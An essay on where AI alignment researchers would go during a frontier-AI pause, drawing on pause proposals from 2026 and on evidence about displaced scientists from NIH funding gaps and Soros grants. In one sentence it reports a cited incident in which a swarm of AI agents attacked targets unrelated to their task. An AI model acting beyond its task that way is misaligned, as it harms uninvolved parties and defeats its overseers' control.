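# AI researchers' outside options compared with those of past displaced scientists

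## What an outside option is, and whom a pause would displace

A pause in frontier AI development would halt or deliberately slow the training of the most capable AI models. The companies that train these models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, are called frontier labs. Many of their technical staff are capabilities researchers, who mainly work on making AI systems more capable. Alignment researchers, who are far fewer and work both inside and outside the labs, mainly work on making AI systems behave as intended or checking whether they do. The usual argument for a pause is that it would give alignment research time to catch up.

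Anyone who makes that case assumes that the alignment researchers would still be at work. They might instead disperse, as earlier scientists did when governments and funders cut off their work. Displaced scientists are researchers who have lost a post, their funding or permission to do a line of work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, for instance, physicists whose salaries had become nearly worthless emigrated, went into business or stayed on. But what people do when their work ends depends a good deal on their alternatives, and most displaced scientists had worse ones than an AI researcher has in 2026.

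### Staying and leaving

An outside option is the best alternative a person could take up if they left or lost their present work. The alternative must be available to them, so a chair at an American university counts only once the university has offered it.

A person stays in a safety role if its pay and its non-pay value together exceed the best alternative, net of the cost of moving. In symbols:

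stay if P + V > A − C

P is the pay of the safety role. V is the role's non-pay value, which one can think of as the pay a person would give up to do this work instead of a job they feel indifferent about. A is the value of the best alternative, including both pay and non-pay value. C is the cost of moving, which includes retraining, relocating, visa trouble, lost colleagues, and company shares forfeited by leaving early. The non-pay part of A can be negative, since an alignment researcher who thinks capabilities work is dangerous may value a capabilities job at well below its salary.

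The two researchers in this example are invented. The first is a physicist at a Moscow institute in 1993. Inflation has cut her pay from the equivalent of $3,000 a year before the Soviet collapse to $600, and a trading company offers her $2,300 for work she finds dull. The second is an alignment researcher at a frontier lab in 2026 who earns $500,000 a year and loses his job when the lab shrinks its safety budget during a pause. A nonprofit offers him $200,000 to continue the same research, and an ordinary software company offers him $550,000. All the figures are illustrative annual amounts, with the cost of moving spread over several years.

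| | Physicist, 1993 | Alignment researcher, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pay plus non-pay value before the shock | 3,000 + 1,000 = 4,000 | 500,000 + 200,000 = 700,000 |
| The same, if they stay in the field afterwards (P + V) | 600 + 1,000 = 1,600 | 200,000 + 200,000 = 400,000 |
| Best alternative less cost of moving (A − C) | 2,300 − 300 = 2,000 | 550,000 − 50,000 = 500,000 |
| Loss to the person who leaves | 50% | 29% |
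| Extra pay needed to keep them | just over 400 | just over 100,000 |

Both the physicist and the alignment researcher leave, but the alignment researcher fares much better, with a smaller proportional loss and a comfortable salary throughout. He also costs 250 times as much to keep. A retention grant, which is money paid to keep displaced researchers in their field or country, can be very small if the recipient has no good alternative. The financier George Soros's emergency grants to ex-Soviet scientists in 1993 were about the size the physicist needs. Ten million dollars a year would retain roughly 25,000 such physicists or a hundred such alignment researchers. Good alternatives spare researchers hardship, and for the same reason make them more expensive to keep in the field.

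The answers are sensitive to the inputs. If the physicist had a firm offer of $30,000 from a foreign university, less $5,000 for the move, the price of keeping her would rise from $400 to $23,400. If the alignment researcher valued safety work at $350,000 a year instead of $200,000, the nonprofit job would be worth $550,000 to him, and he would stay without extra pay.

V is also the hardest term to observe. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, gives a little evidence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, reporting that many of the thousands of people the company has recruited joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. Mowshowitz (2026) cautions in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic hires partly for cultural fit, so a candidate has a reason to cite such a practice whether or not it mattered much. Even a sincere recruit's choice shows only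 that V is above zero, because a well-paid job at Anthropic is a poor test of how much salary anyone would give up.

### The safety workforce

The safety workforce consists of alignment researchers and the policy, evaluation and support staff who work on AI risk. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, estimated its size in September 2025 at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), where two half-time researchers count as one FTE. About 600 were in technical work and 500 in policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 300 technical and 100 non-technical FTEs.

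The author listed the organisations they could find, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn entries and published output, and made what they call "an intuitive guess" at its FTEs. The technical total of 604 FTEs at 67 active organisations is therefore a rough estimate.

The frontier labs employ only 90 of the 604 alignment researchers on that list, or 15%: 40 at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. University groups have about 131. Government bodies have 51, nearly all of them at Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The remaining 332, more than half, work at nonprofits and startups such as METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings. The largest non-technical employers are the European AI Office, with 50, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute,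 with 40. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have 10 non-technical staff each, and the list has no entry for Anthropic's policy staff.

That last gap suggests that the count misses some people. It covers only teams that work full-time on safety at organisations known for it, so it leaves out an academic who does similar work under another label and a lab engineer who spends a third of the week on safeguards. It also includes few Chinese groups. One reader thought Google DeepMind's safety team already had more than 40 people. Another was surprised at how low the lab figures were, and the author conceded that they might be too low.

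The 2025 figure is an undercount, and 900 to 1,200 is a plausible upper range for the true number. A third reader proposed that range after noticing that the author's figures for past years keep rising. The 2022 version had fewer than 50 technical researchers in 2016, and the 2025 version has more than 100. If the 2025 figure needs a similar revision, the true number is 50 to 100% higher. It is an upper range because part of the rise comes from a change of model. The 2025 version credits each organisation with its present staff from the year of its founding, which inflates the early years but doesn't affect how many people are missing today.

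Later figures are partial. If technical FTEs kept growing at the post's rate of 21% a year, they would rise from 604 to about 730 by September 2026. In March 2026, Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, which is the same order of magnitude. The labs' share, however, has almost certainly grown. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff into alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was moving more than 100 others. Not all of them will be doing alignment research, but the move involves more people than were counted at all four labs together in 2025.

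Any of these totals is small compared with the wider job market. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, used a machine-learning classifier to identify American job postings for people who design, train or deploy AI systems. It found about 1.6 million between January 2010 and February 2026, an average of about 100,000 a year. Alignment researchers could not necessarily fill these jobs, but if even one in a hundred suited them, there would be more openings each year than there were technical safety staff in the 2025 count. How many do suit them depends on how portable their skills are, meaning whether other employers would pay about as much for those skills as their current employer does.

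### Three kinds of pause

In a single-company pause, one lab stops or slows its frontier training while the others continue. Its staff keep all their outside options because rival labs are still hiring.

A national pause restricts frontier training in one country, or a few, while other countries continue. Capabilities jobs at home become scarce, and the remaining frontier jobs are abroad, so taking one means dealing with visas, family and export rules. Changing jobs therefore becomes harder for anyone who wants to stay at the frontier, but hardly any harder for someone content to write trading software.

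In a coordinated slowdown, the main labs and governments agree to limit the pace of frontier development. Rival frontier labs then have the least reason to poach researchers, though banks and ordinary software companies can still hire them. The slowdown would also displace many capabilities researchers at once, some of whom might want the same safety jobs.

Whichever form it takes, a pause stops capabilities work directly but does not forbid alignment research. It affects alignment researchers only indirectly, through their employers' budgets, their access to new models and their funders. Under a research ban, by contrast, the displaced scientists are the people whose work the authorities wanted to stop.

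Budgets matter most inside the labs. A lab funds its safety team from revenue and investors' money and pays the team's members partly in equity, so a pause that hurts the lab's prospects can reduce both the team's budget and the value of its members' shares. But a pause may not hurt a lab's prospects. When Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying its next training run by six weeks, its shares rose by roughly 7% at the opening, according to Nolan. One morning's trading is weak evidence of how investors would react to a year-long halt, but it is some evidence against the idea that they will punish any slowdown.

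How much a researcher would lose without access to new models depends on what is left to study in the existing ones. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or to act coherently in the world. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, an alignment researcher could do useful work for a long time without new models, provided the labs keep the existing ones open to outsiders. A researcher who studies how dangerous abilities first appear would run short of material sooner.

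The nonprofits depend most on their funders, whose response to a pause is harder to predict. Donors might give more, since the purpose of a pause is to use the time well, or they might conclude that the emergency is over and give less.

### Pacing in 2026

These distinctions became practical in July 2026, when 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signatories did not ask for a slowdown itself. They said the tools were needed because every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which implies that single-company pauses will be rare and short.

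The signatories included alignment researchers such as Jan Leike of Anthropic, but also Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The signatories slightly outnumbered the entire safety workforce in the 2025 count, so most must do other work at the labs unless that count is wildly wrong. Signing requires little sacrifice and doesn't show how much pay a signer would give up. But the signatures suggest that concern about safety, one ingredient of V, extends well into the capabilities teams.

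Amodei's September essay turned "pacing" into a plan. He gave two reasons for it. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. Pacing, he wrote, "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". It means that companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm it. Amodei set out three steps:

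- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this at once, without waiting for the others.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this needs government help, because it is legally difficult for competitors to agree on such things.
- Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

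The second and third steps would be a coordinated slowdown, first among democracies and then more widely. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace of development. Such a slowdown would not obviously displace alignment researchers. Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two for alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability, which should increase demand for people who can do that work.

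Anthropic's own slowdown has so far brought people into safety and security work rather than driving them out. The company put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January, and the staff it moved into that work came mainly from the teams that build its models. How much this shows about the effects of a pause depends on whether it was really a pause. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) notes that smaller-scale research continued and would make up some of the lost time, though the delay may also be extended. Under a LessWrong post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of pretraining and be between runs anyway. Another reader wrote that Anthropic was doing more than delaying, and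 counted the transfer of researchers to safety work among its other costly steps. That seems right, and the transfers matter more than the training date for the question of where people go.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that a model from the AI Futures Project, Lifland's forecasting group, implies that the six weeks delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Lifland wants a much stricter measure, a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States is serious, followed by an international deal. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

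The disagreement affects the workforce because it is partly about duration. Amodei has in mind a year or two, while Lifland thinks many years of slowdown are needed to make the risk very small. Few people would look for another job over a six-week delay, but over many years, alignment researchers would have to decide whether to stay each time a grant ran out or a bank offered them a job.

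## Four forecasts of where alignment researchers would go

Writers on an AI pause have made or implied four forecasts of what would happen to alignment researchers: they would scatter into other work, go abroad, gather in safety work, or mostly keep their jobs. Almost all of these writers were arguing about whether a pause was wise and mentioned staff only in passing, usually with capabilities researchers in mind. Applying their arguments to alignment researchers therefore often requires an inference they did not make.

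Several of the arguments date from 2023, when GPT-4 was the leading model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months, and thousands of people had signed it. *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's 2023 summary of an online debate about pausing, reports that the debate's organisers could find nobody to defend the six-month pause, although many of the debaters had signed the letter. One of them, David Manheim, came away convinced that the debaters differed mostly in their predictions, not their values. If Manheim was right, evidence about what displaced people do should change some of their minds.

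### They scatter

Alignment and capabilities researchers have much the same training and run experiments on the same models. Under the scattering forecast, when frontier work stops, both groups move to whoever still wants their skills, whether an ordinary product team or a rival lab that has not paused.

The fullest argument about staff leaving is in *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a forum post written in the months after OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Its author, who admits to knowing almost nothing about lab governance, considers a conditional pause, in which a lab stops training once its models reach some level of danger. Such a pause would most affect the people who train frontier models, some of whom would have little left to do. They tend to have high status and long records at the company, so they can rally their colleagues,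 and their inside knowledge and rare skills would speed up any rival that hired them.

OpenAI's staff had just threatened to leave together over Altman's dismissal, and the author would not be surprised if an overnight pause caused a backlash of similar size. A lab that foresees this has a strong reason never to pause, and the labs that do pause will keep losing staff to those that don't. The departures also help more companies reach the dangerous level of capability at which the first lab stopped.

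One reader of the post thought equity pay would cause more staff to leave. Suppose an engineer earns $1 million a year, $600,000 of it in shares. If a pause halves their value, her pay falls to $700,000, and she will leave for a rival offering $1 million unless staying is worth more than $300,000 a year to her. The reader wanted labs to pay mainly in money that keeps its value, and another reader suggested that labs buy back the shares employees already hold.

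The author thinks labs can prevent much of this. They could warn staff early, perhaps with an internal prediction market on the chance of a pause. They could also keep an up-to-date plan for who would do what, and offer unhappy employees paid time off, for several years if necessary. A sceptical reader replied that paying people not to work would help only for a short time. In the reader's view, frontier skills were scarce because at most a few thousand people had ever had access to large computing clusters, and the market would soon train tens of thousands more.

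All of this concerns capabilities researchers in a single-company pause. Extending it to alignment researchers is an inference, and only part of it applies. Alignment researchers at the same lab hold the same kind of shares and could take many of the same jobs. But the lab has paused for the sake of their work, so they have much less reason to be angry.

Capabilities staff may also be less hostile to a slowdown than the author feared. The number of frontier-company employees who have signed *Pacing the Frontier* has grown to 1,386. But they asked for tools to slow the whole frontier, and one signatory commented that this "works only if it is done internationally". Someone who would welcome a joint slowdown might still resent one by their employer alone.

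Nora Belrose, an AI researcher who opposed a pause in the 2023 debate, argued that it would hinder alignment research. She said that engineers rarely get a complex system right at the first attempt, so they build it, watch how it fails and correct it. During a pause, alignment researchers could test their ideas only on models no stronger than GPT-4, which Belrose considered fairly well aligned already. She also doubted that anyone could stop capabilities work while letting alignment work continue, since the methods that had turned language models into helpful assistants had arguably made them more capable too.

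Belrose drew her evidence from the period before OpenAI launched GPT-3 in 2020. Alignment researchers had nothing resembling a general intelligence to study, so they worked on theory, philosophical argument and toy experiments. Belrose thought that most of this work had taught them little and that some of it had misled them. She expected a pause to bring on another such period, in which plausible but false ideas would become orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

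Another debater, Daniel Filan, objected that one of her examples, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, got some things right and even described something like the direction the field later took. A bigger problem with the comparison is that researchers had no capable models before 2020, whereas a pause would leave them the models that already exist. In 2023 that meant GPT-4, but in 2026 it means systems from which Amodei thinks researchers can learn far more. Belrose's argument is therefore much weaker against a pause today than it was against one in 2023.

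Some supporters of a pause accepted her premise anyway. *Pause For Thought* describes a "surgical pause", in which the leading labs would stop just before they could build dangerous AI, so that alignment researchers had the best possible models to work on, and would start again just before China caught up. But nobody may know when either moment has come.

Belrose predicted poor research. A natural inference is that the researchers would leave, though Belrose did not say so. In the stay-or-leave condition, futile work lowers V, the non-pay value of the job, without changing A, the value of the best alternative. People who came to do useful research and found that they couldn't would eventually take the product job. Belrose also expected governments to vet safety research in case it advanced capabilities, which would slow the research and give researchers another reason to leave.

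### They go abroad

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, warned that people who campaigned for a global pause in AI development might get a partial one. Some countries would stop, others would carry on, and many researchers would move to work on scaling, which means making models more capable by training larger ones with more computing power. Even so, Karnofsky, who disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president, wrote that if everyone shared his view of the risks, there would be a global pause, backed by regulation, on making general AI more capable and on building more of the hardware for it. He had not held that view a few years earlier.

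Karnofsky also worried about a domestic law with so many loopholes that obeying it was nearly voluntary. The people most concerned about the risks might then drop out of AI development while the least concerned raced ahead. Protective work would fall even further behind capabilities work, whether or not anyone moved abroad.

Belrose similarly expected "a brain drain of the least safety-conscious AI researchers" to labs in countries that had not paused. These researchers could work remotely, so they would not necessarily have to leave home. She also expected the governments of those countries to encourage investment and research to leap ahead while they had the chance.

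Karnofsky did not consider the loss of researchers decisive. He thought an American moratorium on larger training runs, passed into law with broad public support, would probably be good even before any progress on enforcing it abroad, because it would show other countries how serious the matter was. He thought a pause would probably be bad if it rested on executive orders that the next administration was likely to cancel. He had little confidence in either judgment.

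Both writers had a national pause in mind, and Karnofsky was explicitly describing people who would go abroad to do capabilities work. Neither predicted that alignment researchers would emigrate, and Belrose's wording suggests that they would be among the last to go. Her other argument could still support the case that they would leave. If alignment research needs the newest models, and only labs abroad are still building them, alignment researchers have a professional reason to move there. They also have a moral reason, since the most dangerous systems would be there.

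A one-year American pause could be enough to put the most advanced models in China, if Chinese labs kept up their pace. In a passage that StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models.

Governments might not let researchers leave. One reader of the employee-incentives post expected countries to nationalise the labs based there and forbid AI researchers to emigrate or work for anyone but the state. The reader was describing governments that refuse to pause because they want the technology for military use. A government that did pause might want the same ban, to keep its researchers from helping a rival.

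### They concentrate in safety

Amodei always asked what anyone would do with the extra time from a pause, and he had no good answer until models became worth studying. He still rejects a full stop, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

Researchers would use the delay to study current models and learn how to build AI well and what can go wrong when developers don't. Outside evaluators would examine how companies train models as well as the finished products. During Anthropic's own delay, staff are also working to better protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei does not predict where alignment researchers would go, but it is reasonable to infer that this programme needs more of them than the field has, and that labs with money to spend would try to hire them.

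Money might buy alignment research done by AI systems as well as by people. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), written by an Anthropic employee in a personal capacity, also starts from the point that safety progress takes time, and it puts a lot of weight on automated alignment research, in which AI systems do much of the work. To the extent that this succeeds, the number of people working on safety matters less, and their access to strong models and computing power matters more.

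Some people include the concentration of talent in their definition of a pause. In a discussion under the LessWrong post *Anthropic and taking technical philosophy more seriously*, one commenter defines a one-year pause as spending one year's worth of delay on safety. An AI company could do this by halting progress for a year and putting all its resources into safety, or by putting half of its computing power and researchers into well-chosen safety work for two years. This is a useful way to measure a pause, but it assumes the forecast is correct. If the researchers spent the year at other companies, it would not count as a pause under this definition, no matter how many training runs the labs cancelled.

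Readers of *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* disagreed about whether capabilities researchers could switch to safety at short notice. One doubted that a large company could redirect much of its workforce within days or weeks, and suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a safety project to join if a pause came. Another replied that software companies reorganise like this all the time, that the people who keep servers running or clean data would hardly notice the change, and that good researchers probably have safety ideas they have been putting off. A third thought it would depend on the size of the existing safety effort, because a lab that already gave safety tens of percent of its resources could gradually absorb everyone else, while a lab with a tiny safety team could not.

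Employees might also make the switch without waiting for their managers. *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, a forum post from 2026, proposes a conditional pledge. Each signer would promise to stop advancing AI models for at least K months if at least N employees of every frontier lab made the same promise. The proposer leaves N and K open and wants to survey lab staff first about what they would accept. The provisional list of labs is OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta AI, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. A website would check where each signer worked but publish only a tally for each lab, without the lab's name. It would reveal who had signed only once the condition was met.

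The idea for the AI pledge came partly from synthetic biologists who agreed to stop work towards mirror life, organisms made of mirror-image molecules, because they could not rule out a catastrophe. Signers of the pledge could take a holiday or unpaid leave, or walk out against company policy. They could also come to work and refuse to work on anything but safety, which would shift their labour from capabilities to safety rather than withdraw it.

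The proposer is frank about the obstacles:

- Signers could lose their jobs, and some do not have the savings to go without pay for months.
- About two-thirds of the top AI talent in the United States received its education elsewhere. Those who hold H-1B work visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor if they lost their jobs.
- Staff at Chinese labs might face government scrutiny and penalties beyond dismissal.

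The condition applies to every lab, so too few signatures at any one of them would also block the scheme. Even if the condition were met, most of the options would free researchers' time without directing it to safety. One reader wanted a stronger pledge that explicitly called on signers to work on safety.

The pledge would in effect be a short coordinated slowdown by capabilities researchers. Alignment researchers could continue their work, and many capabilities researchers might temporarily join them. If anyone sets up the pledge, the number of people who take it will be better evidence of what lab staff would give up than the signatures on *Pacing the Frontier*, because keeping the pledge would require a sacrifice.

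### Few are displaced

The remaining forecast is that safety researchers would stay at their labs during a slowdown. None of these writers quite states it, but it is an inference from Amodei's description of a slowdown and from Anthropic's conduct during its own. A slowdown delays the next model, but the lab keeps selling its existing models. Those sales and investors' money pay the safety team, so its members keep their jobs and have no new reason to look elsewhere.

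Anthropic is well placed to do this. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record and began trading on 19 November, eleven days before Amodei announced the delay. According to Rojas, the company has withdrawn none of its current models, and the first staff it moved to alignment and security work were moved indefinitely. Amodei argues that labs could slow down together without sacrificing their commercial advantage.

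Some forms of slowdown would barely affect anyone's job. One rule Amodei proposes for legislation is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a lab could not use a significantly stronger new model to make later models more capable. Anthropic is trying out a 14-day version. As Amodei describes it, the rule restricts only capabilities work, so alignment researchers could presumably use the new model before their capabilities colleagues. Lifland's group estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, on the generous assumption that the rule covered every improvement to a model from January 2027. If that is roughly right, labs could slow frontier AI development appreciably without dismissing anyone.

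The forecast is most convincing for lab employees if the slowdown is coordinated or short. In a longer pause by a single company, customers could switch to OpenAI or Google, which, as Rojas notes, have kept updating their models frequently. If a slowdown lasted many years, as Lifland wants, a lab would have to depend on ageing products and patient shareholders. The forecast also hardly applies to the majority of alignment researchers, at least in the 2025 count, who work at nonprofits and startups and don't depend on the labs' earnings.

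### Where the forecasts part

These forecasts are largely compatible. A national pause could send some capabilities researchers to foreign labs and others into safety teams, while most alignment researchers stayed where they were. Karnofsky and Amodei do not contradict each other, since Karnofsky was worried about people who scale models during a pause that only some countries join, and Amodei is describing what labs could do if they slowed down together.

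The forecasts do conflict over alignment researchers in a pause that lasts for years, when some of them lose a post or a grant. They might then leave the field, follow the frontier abroad or find another safety employer, and there might be so few of them that it hardly matters. Which of these happens depends on five points:

1. Whether anyone replaces the lost funding. For researchers to concentrate in safety, new money has to arrive before they have settled into other jobs. If it comes late or not at all, they scatter.
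2. Whether industry pay would draw them away. Scattering is likely if other employers pay much more and alignment researchers respond to pay as most people do. It is less likely if they would give up a large part of a salary to stay.
3. Whether they can use their skills, and keep them up, outside the frontier labs. If Belrose was right that alignment research goes bad without the newest models, a nonprofit with money but no access to those models could not hold them for long.
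4. What the smallness of the field does. A few departures might break up a team and set off more, or a few hundred people who know one another might move together. A small field may also struggle to train capabilities researchers who arrive in large numbers.
5. Whether labs in countries that have not paused would hire them, and whether they would accept. Emigration needs both, and the 2023 warnings were about people who wanted to build more capable AI.

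## Whether replacement funding keeps displaced scientists in their field

Replacement funding has kept displaced scientists at work before, in one case with very little money. It made the most difference to people who had few other ways to stay in research. The best evidence comes from delays of weeks or months to American health-research grants and from the collapse of Soviet science funding.

### When the money comes late

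The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of health research, supports many university labs through a grant called the R01. The grant usually lasts four or five years, after which the lab head applies to renew it. Even a successful renewal can arrive late if Congress has not passed a budget or if the first application failed. Many postdocs and technicians depend on these grants for their pay.

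Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024), in *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, followed the staff of NIH-funded labs. They studied only grants that the NIH renewed, so every lab got its money in the end. About a fifth of the renewals between 2005 and 2018 came after a funding gap of 30 days or more, and the median of these gaps was 88 days. The researchers used university payment records to identify who had been paid from each lab's grants in the year before its R01 expired, and US tax records to find what those people earned afterwards. The main results cover about 4,200 people in 600 labs that had only one R01.

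People often leave university labs, so counting departures after a funding gap would not show whether the gap caused them. Tham and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period. In single-grant labs whose money came on time, the share of staff with no American earnings rose from 4.2% in the year before the grant expired to 12.3% five years later, an increase of 8.1 percentage points from ordinary turnover. If the share in late-funded labs rose by 11.1 points, the funding gap would account for the extra 3 points. This holds only if both groups would have changed by the same amount had all the money come on time.

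The effect averaged 3 points over the five years after the grant expired. The paper describes this as an increase of almost 40%, meaning 37% of the ordinary 8.1-point rise. About half of the extra people without American earnings were also missing from the 2020 census, so they had probably left the country. The others were living in the United States without paid work, or had gone abroad and come back.

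| Group | Extra share with no American earnings after a gap | Of those, share who had left the country by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| All staff of single-grant labs | 3.0 points | about half |
| Graduate students and postdocs | 6.1 points | about 70% |
| Faculty | no clear effect | – |
| Born in the United States | 3.5 points | about 30% |
| Born abroad | 1.8 points, not statistically significant | nearly all |
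| Staff of labs with several R01s | no clear effect | – |

Trainees suffered most, probably because they were on temporary contracts, while many faculty had permanent posts and some university funding. People born abroad seem to have been more likely to keep their American jobs than people born in the United States, perhaps because losing a job can mean losing a visa. But the estimate for the foreign-born is so imprecise that the two groups may not have differed.

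Labs with several R01s could move salaries from one grant to another, and their staff, about 13,500 people, were no more likely to stop working in the United States after a funding gap. This is a useful check on the method, because if badly run labs were more likely both to get their money late and to lose people, the larger labs would be expected to lose people too. The late-funded single-grant labs had also been publishing slightly more than the others beforehand, and adjusting for how many times each lab had applied barely changed the results.

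Highly trained biologists who lost a university post did not find better-paid work in industry. Among people who had American earnings in every year afterwards, those from the late-funded labs earned about 20% less than their counterparts. They were more likely to have moved to another university job, but no more likely to have found a new one in industry. The 20% figure leaves out anyone who stopped earning for a year or more, so the authors suspect the true loss was larger.

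Many also seem to have done less science. In a given year, about 87% of the extra people with no American earnings also had no publications. This is weaker evidence that they left research than it looks, because nearly half the staff were technicians, undergraduates and others who may seldom have published anyway.

Funding gaps of more than 90 days did no more damage than shorter ones. Staff have to decide what to do before anyone knows whether the money is coming, and one university's union contract required labs to warn them six months ahead if funding was not yet secure. One lab head described a technician who had already started another job by the time the grant came through.

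In alignment research, a nonprofit with one main donor is in much the same position as a lab with one R01. If the donor took six months to decide how to respond to a pause, the nonprofit could lose staff even if the donor then paid in full. A safety team inside a profitable company is more like a lab with several grants, because the company can cover a gap if it chooses to.

### A year's pay for $500

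In December 1992 George Soros promised $100 million over two years to scientists in the former Soviet Union, some of whom were earning as little as $7 a month. His International Science Foundation wanted to pay people quickly, so it adopted a simple rule. Any basic scientist who had published three papers in qualifying journals since 1988 could claim $500, about a year's salary. The rule excluded those who had earned more than $1,000 in 1992 or spent over three months of that year working abroad. Applicants promised to give most of 1993 to their research, but nobody checked whether they did. The foundation paid more than 26,000 scientists within four months of the announcement, at a cost of roughly $13 million.

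The simple rule made the grants unusually easy to study. In a draft of *Saving Soviet Science*, Ganguli (2011) compared scientists who narrowly qualified with scientists who narrowly missed. For example, two physicists of about the same age in Moscow might each have published two papers in 1992 and one earlier. If one published her earlier paper in 1988 and the other published his in 1987, only she qualified, but there is little reason to think either was the better physicist. If many such pairs diverged after 1993, the grant is the likely cause.

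Many scientists who qualified did not apply, and Ganguli had to reconstruct eligibility from publication databases because the foundation had destroyed the original applications. Just above the cutoff, 26% of scientists had the grant, compared with 11% just below it. Clearing the cutoff therefore raised the chance of having a grant by only 15 percentage points, so Ganguli had to scale up any difference in outcomes to estimate the grant's effect on a recipient.

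Ganguli counted scientists as still in science if they published at least one paper in the period. From 1998 to 2002, 55.4% of those just above the line did so, against 49.5% of those just below. If the grant caused the whole difference, it raised the share of recipients who stayed in science by 5.9 ÷ 0.15, or roughly 39 percentage points. Ganguli's full estimate, which also uses scientists further from the line, is 41 points, with a margin of error of more than 30 points either way.

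The effect on publications is better established. In the four years after the grants, scientists just below the cutoff averaged 1.7 papers. For scientists near the cutoff, receiving a grant added 1.9 papers, more than doubling their output. The grants had no clear effect on whether scientists were still publishing at all until after those four years. Ganguli suggests that the money may have supported scientists through the worst of the crisis, helped them keep up ties with colleagues, or led them to expect more funding.

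The grant's effect seems to have depended heavily on location. Outside Moscow, it raised the chance of staying in science by 38 percentage points in the first period and 62 in the second. Ganguli found no such effect in Moscow, but the estimates there are too imprecise to show that the grant made no difference. A weaker effect in Moscow would be expected, since higher living costs meant $500 bought less, private employers paid better, and foreign foundations were closer at hand. In the terms of the stay-or-leave condition, a Moscow scientist had a higher A, and the same grant added less to P.

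The abstract of the published version, Ganguli's *Saving Soviet Science* (2017), confirms that publications more than doubled, more scientists stayed in science and the effects were long-lasting. It mentions neither the Moscow comparison nor emigration, so the findings on both are best treated as provisional. *History Offers Way Forward for Ukrainian Scientific System* (Ganguli, Rose and colleagues, 2023), written for general readers, describes the long-run result in terms of the scientists who missed the grants, who were 40% less likely to be doing research ten years later.

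By the 2011 estimate, 41 of every 100 recipients stayed in science because of a $500 payment, so Soros spent only about $1,200 for each scientist who would otherwise have left. The estimate applies only to people near the cutoff, who had published little. Many of the stronger scientists might have stayed without help, and others had better offers.

Soros meant the foundation to support them only until other donors provided more permanent money, but three years later they had not done so, Gwynne reported in *George Soros Reduces Scope Of His International Science Foundation*. That makes the lasting effect of the first grants more impressive, though some recipients probably also benefited from the foundation's eight other programmes.

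### Whether grants keep scientists from going abroad

Ganguli's results on emigration are harder to interpret. Among Moscow scientists who continued to publish, the individual grant reduced the chance of emigrating by 32 percentage points. That number is hard to take literally, since only about 10% of all still-publishing scientists just below the cutoff, in Moscow and elsewhere, had emigrated. The grant may still have reduced emigration. For someone who could barely afford to eat, going abroad might have been the only way to remain a scientist, and a year's pay would have removed that need.

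A second Soros grant seems to have had the opposite effect. It gave $1,000 each to about 2,000 research teams whose leaders had published in the most influential journals. Ganguli matched leaders of funded teams with similar scientists whose teams did not get the grant, and found that the funded leaders were 5.7 percentage points more likely to emigrate. They had to share the money among their staff, so they did not simply use it to move abroad. Ganguli thinks that a working team kept them productive, so that a job abroad remained possible.

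A grant can improve a person's outside option as well as their present job. This seems quite likely for alignment researchers, because a fellowship that lets someone publish good work through a long pause also makes them more attractive to labs that are still hiring.

Western governments feared in particular that emigrating Soviet weapons experts would sell their knowledge to hostile states, so they set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) to support civilian research by scientists with weapons-related expertise. The ISTC programme later paid for a survey to evaluate its own work. Deborah Ball, an analyst at the American weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, carried it out with the sociologist Theodore Gerber.

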